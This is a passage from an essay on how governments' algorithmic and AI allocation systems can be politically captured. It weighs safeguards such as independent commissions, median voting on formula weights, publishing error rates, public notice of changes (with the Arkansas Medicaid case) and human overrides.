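Ministers have the broadest formal power, since they can replace the supplier and overrule the agency, but they may know the least about what the system does. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that real control can pass to whoever selects the records and drafts the decisions, even when someone else signs them. Niu compares this to imperial China, where court eunuchs who started as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. A minister who approves a list of grants that a language model has ranked and summarised could be in a position similar to the emperor's.

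Niu also found that, across many countries from 2016 to 2024, those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu interprets this as a sign that these governments deal with failures internally, where the public can't see them. But they may instead have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish the two explanations.

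Agencies probably have the most influence over everyday results, because they can adjust a threshold or slow down appeals without changing a law or a contract. A supplier knows more about its model than either the minister or the agency, but less about which districts matter politically, so it would usually need a politician's help to favour them. The most serious risk may therefore be a minister who knows whom to favour working with a supplier who knows how to do it without an obvious change to the rules. A researcher could look for this by running old and new versions of a model on the same cases and checking whether the government's strongholds gained from the update.

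## Which safeguards protect the setting of objectives?

A minister who wants software to favour the government's strongholds has to get its objective changed, preferably without outsiders noticing. Some safeguards have other people set the objective, and others expose changes to it. A third kind leaves the objective alone and lets an official reject the software's result.

### Independent rule-setters and fixed dates

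An independent commission blocks the most direct route to capture, in which politicians choose weights that benefit them. The best evidence comes from India, where Khemani found that the Finance Commission's transfers did not favour the ruling party's allies. *Data, Transparency and Innovation in Resource Allocation* (2023) notes that national governments of all parties have generally accepted the commission's recommendations in full. India's states have their own finance commissions, which are meant to do the same for local governments but have been less effective. Creating a commission is therefore not enough, and much of the national commission's influence probably comes from governments' habit of accepting its recommendations.

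A government can also influence a commission through the instructions it writes. EY notes that earlier Finance Commissions received a detailed list of things to consider, while the sixteenth could choose its own methods, including which census to use. Using a newer census gives less money to states with slow population growth, so a government that chooses the census year can decide part of how the money is divided before the commission meets. The sixteenth commission had less choice of census than it seemed, because India had not carried out its 2021 census and the 2011 figures were still the latest.

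Politicians can also replace the rule-setters or overrule them. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, in a case that Caputo discusses. An American agency that sets weights may now find it hard to resist a president who wants different ones. In 2018 Australia's parliament passed a law that overrode its independent commission's method, without needing to dismiss anyone.

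Fixed revision dates stop a government from choosing to reopen the formula just before an election, but they also let lobbies know exactly when to campaign. If revisions and elections both come every five years, a badly chosen starting year could put every revision just before a vote. Fixed dates also hurt a district whose main employer closes a year after a revision, because it must wait for the next one. An emergency clause would help that district, but ministers could also use it to help their friends.

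### What India's commission does not publish

A commission independent of ministers may still favour someone, and outsiders can check this only if they can see how it reached its results. Chakraborty and Nayudu (2025), in *Finance Commission’s workings need a greater degree of transparency*, call the commissions' data and formula "completely opaque to the public". They quote Rajaraman's earlier complaint that commissions rarely justified changes to the formula and withheld the databases they had assembled at public expense. Because governments accept the recommendations without amendment, nobody is likely to correct a badly chosen weight in the formula later.

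The sixteenth commission later published its weights, its reasons and the states' demands, so "completely opaque" is too strong. But Policy Circle's *Finance Commission narrows fiscal transparency for states* reports that the commission projected the growth of each state's economy to 2030–31 and published only the total for all states. The commission's secretary, Ritvik Pandey, replied that earlier commissions had used such projections mainly to calculate grants for states with revenue shortfalls, and that this one had recommended no such grants. M. Govinda Rao, a member of an earlier commission, added that the tax-sharing formula uses only past data.

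Both points are correct, so the missing projections can't hide bias in the tax shares. But the decision to end the grants also left some states worse off, and several states had argued that they needed the money to cover the high cost of delivering services. The projections would help outsiders estimate how much each state lost. To detect capture in the formula itself, it would be more useful to see the criteria the commission tried and rejected, with the shares each would have given every state.

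### Agreeing on principles before seeing the shares

A commission that can see each state's share while it debates the weights can work backwards from the result it wants. It could prevent this by first agreeing on what the money is for. In the example where three districts divide 100 million, district A receives 20 + 30*w* million, where *w* is the weight on poverty. If the negotiators agree that every poor resident should bring a district the same amount, *w* must be 100% and A receives 50 million. If they agree that every resident, poor or not, should bring the same amount, *w* must be zero and A receives 20 million. If they agree only that poverty and population both matter, they can still bargain over almost all of the 30 million between those two results.

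This safeguard, like others that rely on uncertainty, is weak when negotiators know their own position. Politicians from populous district C can guess which principle suits them without seeing a table of shares.

The safeguard may work better for a trained predictor, because nobody can be sure which districts it will treat badly until developers have built it. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply voting theory to AI development and recommend agreeing at the start on the measures and thresholds a system must meet before anyone uses it. They also warn that it may be unclear afterwards whether the system has met them. Suppose the limit on wrongful denials is 5%, and tests put the rate at 5.2%, give or take half a point. An agency that wants to launch the system will be tempted to call this a pass, so the agreement should also specify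 who decides doubtful cases.

Keeping each region's share hidden permanently would be a mistake, since the shares may show that a formula accidentally leaves an isolated region with almost nothing. A commission could publish its first formula before calculating the shares, then explain any later change using the principles it had already announced.

### Letting people vote on a weight

Asking many people to propose a weight is another way to stop a narrow group from choosing it. Pollack and colleagues chose their own ratio for how much worse it is to lose a usable kidney than to skip the transplant queue unnecessarily. A transplant authority could instead ask patients, surgeons and donors' families to propose ratios.

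Participants who expect the authority to average their answers have a reason to exaggerate. Taking the median, the middle answer when sorted, removes most of this incentive. The table shows what happens when people propose a percentage weight on poverty.

| Proposed weights | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 40 | 30 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 50 | 36 | 40 |

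In the second row, the person who wanted 50 asks for 100. This raises the mean by ten points but does not change the median, because that person's answer was already above it. They could move the median only by proposing less than 30, which would make the result worse for them. Anyone who only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own preference therefore does best by stating that preference honestly.

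The third row shows a weakness of the median, which is that a lobby that can't gain by exaggerating can still gain by recruiting people who share its view. Two newcomers who also want 50 raise the median by ten points, more than they raise the mean.

The median also makes it harder for whoever writes the question to influence the answer. In the kidney system, a ratio of *r* means leaving the queue when the chance that someone will accept the kidney is below *r*/(1 + *r*). Suppose three people propose ratios of 1, 2 and 4, which correspond to thresholds of 50%, 67% and 80%. The median gives a threshold of 67% whether officials ask for ratios or thresholds. The average gives 70% if they ask for ratios and about 66% if they ask for thresholds.

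This protection can fail when a formula has three or more weights that must total 100%. In the next table, the medians add up to only 80%, so officials scale them up.

| | Poverty | Population | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Second participant | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Third participant | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Median, scaled to 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

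If the first participant claims to want 80%, 0% and 20%, the median for population falls to 20% and the scaled result becomes about 43%, 29% and 29%. This is closer overall to what that participant really wanted, so exaggerating helps again. Most grant formulas have at least three criteria, so a government can't take the median of each weight and assume that everyone has answered honestly.

### Who chooses the voters?

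Bachmann and colleagues say nobody has solved the harder problem of choosing the measures of success and their thresholds together. Suppose three people set limits on a benefits system's mistakes. One would accept at most 5% wrongful denials and 20% wrongful grants, another at most 20% and 5%, and the third at most 10% of each. The median limit is 10% for each type of mistake. A system with exactly those error rates meets both median limits, yet two of the three people would reject it.

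They also leave open who should take part and how much each group's opinion should count. People strongly affected by a system may deserve more influence, but a government could use the same argument to give its supporters extra votes. Bachmann and colleagues suggest settling these questions democratically too, for example through a council with expert advisers, though somebody would still have to choose the council.

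Drawing participants at random would make it much harder to pack a meeting. But officials would still have to decide whether to draw them from benefit claimants, taxpayers or all adults, and these groups would probably choose different penalties for wrongful grants.

Developers may also ignore the result of a consultation. Bachmann and colleagues point out that developers can easily cite technical requirements to dismiss public opinion. One test they propose compares a system's output with and without a group's stated preferences, and counts how often the group does worse for having stated them. A government could use this test to check whether a consultation had any effect, at least if the system takes such preferences as an input.

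### What an agency can reveal without helping people cheat

Publishing an objective makes it harder to hide a favour in it, but agencies often reply that applicants would use the details to game the system. In Colombia, false poverty scores spread after officials learned how to calculate them, which suggests that the risk can be serious. Cofone and Strandburg point out that secrecy also protects agencies from criticism of careless or self-serving design, so the argument needs checking. Their example is New York City's school admissions, which combine priority rules with random lottery numbers. School officials kept the process secret, citing trade secrets and the risk of gaming, although parents have little chance of manipulating a random number.

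According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure makes gaming a serious danger only when four conditions are all met. First, the system must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what it tries to measure. Second, the disclosed details must concern something that applicants can change. Third, the change must be worth the effort or expense. Fourth, it must improve their score without making them more eligible. Publishing the weight on a district's area doesn't meet the second condition, because a mayor can't enlarge the district. Telling job applicants that a course in a particular program counts in their favour may not meet the fourth, because those who take the course become better qualified.

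Trade secrets are usually a weaker excuse for withholding information at a public agency than at a company. If an agency orders a custom system, the contract already pays for the supplier's research, so the supplier doesn't need secrecy to recover the cost. A supplier that sells the same product to many customers has a better case for secrecy.

Cofone and Strandburg want agencies to publish how often their systems make each kind of mistake, overall and for each group. These error rates give competitors and would-be cheats almost nothing to use, and they can reveal a badly chosen objective. In this invented example, each group of districts has 1,000 claims, of which 500 are eligible.

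| | Government strongholds | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful grants | 80 | 20 |
| Wrongful denials | 20 | 80 |
| Total grants | 560 | 440 |

The system is 90% accurate in both groups, so comparing overall accuracy would not reveal any difference between them. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, showed a similar pattern. Its overall error rates were about the same for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

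The pattern of an agency's mistakes can also show whether preventing gaming is a good reason for secrecy. Gaming leads to wrongful grants, so an agency that already makes many of them and does little about it can't easily claim that preventing a few more justifies secrecy.

An uneven pattern does not prove capture, because one region may have worse records. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore presume something is wrong and let the agency show otherwise. They would treat an agency's failure to produce any error figures as a warning in itself.

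Their method is less reliable when the agency measures mistakes against the wrong target. They suggest it is reasonable to consider a system unbiased if its pattern of errors is the same for two groups. But the American hospital software looked fair when judged by costs and biased when judged by health. An agency can reduce this problem by having people review some cases from scratch, as long as the sample is large. Suppose the true rates of wrongful denial are 10% in one group and 14% in another. If people reviewed 200 eligible applicants from each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about six points, so they could easily miss the four-point gap.

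Applicants could exploit some details, such as the weight given to an answer that is easy to fake. An agency can show these details to an auditor or a court instead of the public. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest disclosing information in stages, starting with the objective, the sources of the data and the errors, and disclosing more if these raise doubts. But auditors can be captured too, especially if the agency or its supplier pays them.

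### Making agencies announce changes

An audit may come too late for someone who has already lost a benefit. Requiring public notice prevents agencies from changing a rule quietly and gives people who would be worse off time to object. Arkansas shows how courts can enforce this requirement and how an agency can get around it.

From 2016, Arkansas's Department of Human Services used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would receive. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given adequate public notice, and barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The newspaper reported that the programme served about 8,800 people, many of whom lost hours of help with tasks like dressing and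 bathing. The recipients who sued alleged that the switch from nurses' assessments had cut their hours by 43% on average. Earlier in the case, the state's supreme court had upheld a temporary order in their favour, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

Within days of Griffen's ruling, the department got approval for an emergency rule that let it use the algorithm without public notice (Associated Press, 2018). Griffen called this "deliberate and calculated disobedience", suspended the rule and found the department in contempt of court. The department dropped its plan for a permanent rule, then asked whether it could start again with a public hearing and comments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state's supreme court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, holding that the department had complied with the order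 by adopting the emergency rule, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The notice requirement let a court stop the algorithm without deciding how many hours of care anyone needed. For the same reason, it could not guarantee anyone more hours. A department that holds a hearing, reads the comments and gives its reasons may still adopt the same algorithm. Emergency powers are a particular weakness, because an agency that has skipped the normal procedure can claim that stopping now would disrupt its services. An emergency rule that expired quickly and could not be renewed would do less damage.

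Public notice is harder to apply to AI systems that change often. Caputo wants some updates to go through a new public process, and proposes that agencies keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. Deciding which updates should require that process is difficult. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. If each high-impact system were updated once a month and every update needed public notice, agencies would have to run 5,340 procedures a year.

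An agency could rerun last year's cases on the new version and give notice if enough decisions changed. Comparing only the total number of approvals would miss an update that moved 150 approvals from opposition districts to government strongholds. The agency should also compare the new version with the last one that went through a public process. Otherwise, it could split the change into ten updates that move 15 approvals each, and each might be too small to require notice.

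### Can officials correct the system?

Many governments rely on a person to check an automated decision before it takes effect. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

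An override can correct mistakes nobody foresaw, such as recording an amputee who needs care as having no foot problems. But Green concludes from earlier research that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police greatly overestimated the accuracy of matches from a facial recognition system. American judges have often detained defendants whom a risk-scoring tool recommended for release, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can even make people more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

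Some arithmetic shows why useful oversight is difficult. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. Officials correct a share *h* of these mistakes, but also overturn a share *f* of the correct decisions. If all mistakes are equally serious, their overrides reduce the total only when

*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and officials catch half of its mistakes, the officials do more harm than good once they overturn more than about 5.6% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong in only 2% of cases, the limit falls to about 1%. So a more accurate system needs more careful overseers, even though they will have fewer mistakes to keep them alert.

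The evidence is mixed. Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and Senegal's tax inspectors did better than an algorithm at choosing firms to audit. Officials probably help most when they know something relevant that isn't in the data.

Overrides can also restore favouritism, for example if an official reverses rejections only for claims from loyal districts. Green mentions agencies that require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for an override, and recommends checking the records for racial disparities. The same records could reveal political disparities. If government strongholds had 40% of the rejected claims but 70% of the favourable overrides, the office would need to explain the difference.

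Some official guidance could make this problem worse. British and European regulators have warned that if staff agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. An office could respond by encouraging staff to disagree more often, even without a good reason.

Letting officials override individual decisions gives little protection against a captured objective. A caseworker who sees one file at a time may find every refusal reasonable and never notice that most of them come from the same region. In the American hospital case, doctors had the final say over enrolment but corrected little of the software's bias.

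Green also objects that a human checker makes a doubtful system look safe. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing if they kept their discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the scores if they are not allowed to change any sentence, and that if they are allowed to, the court should have examined their quality more closely. Human checkers can also be blamed for other people's choices. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators.

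Green would make agencies explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that their staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. A council majority might still approve a benefits system that favours its own districts, so the agency's report should show the expected results for each district.
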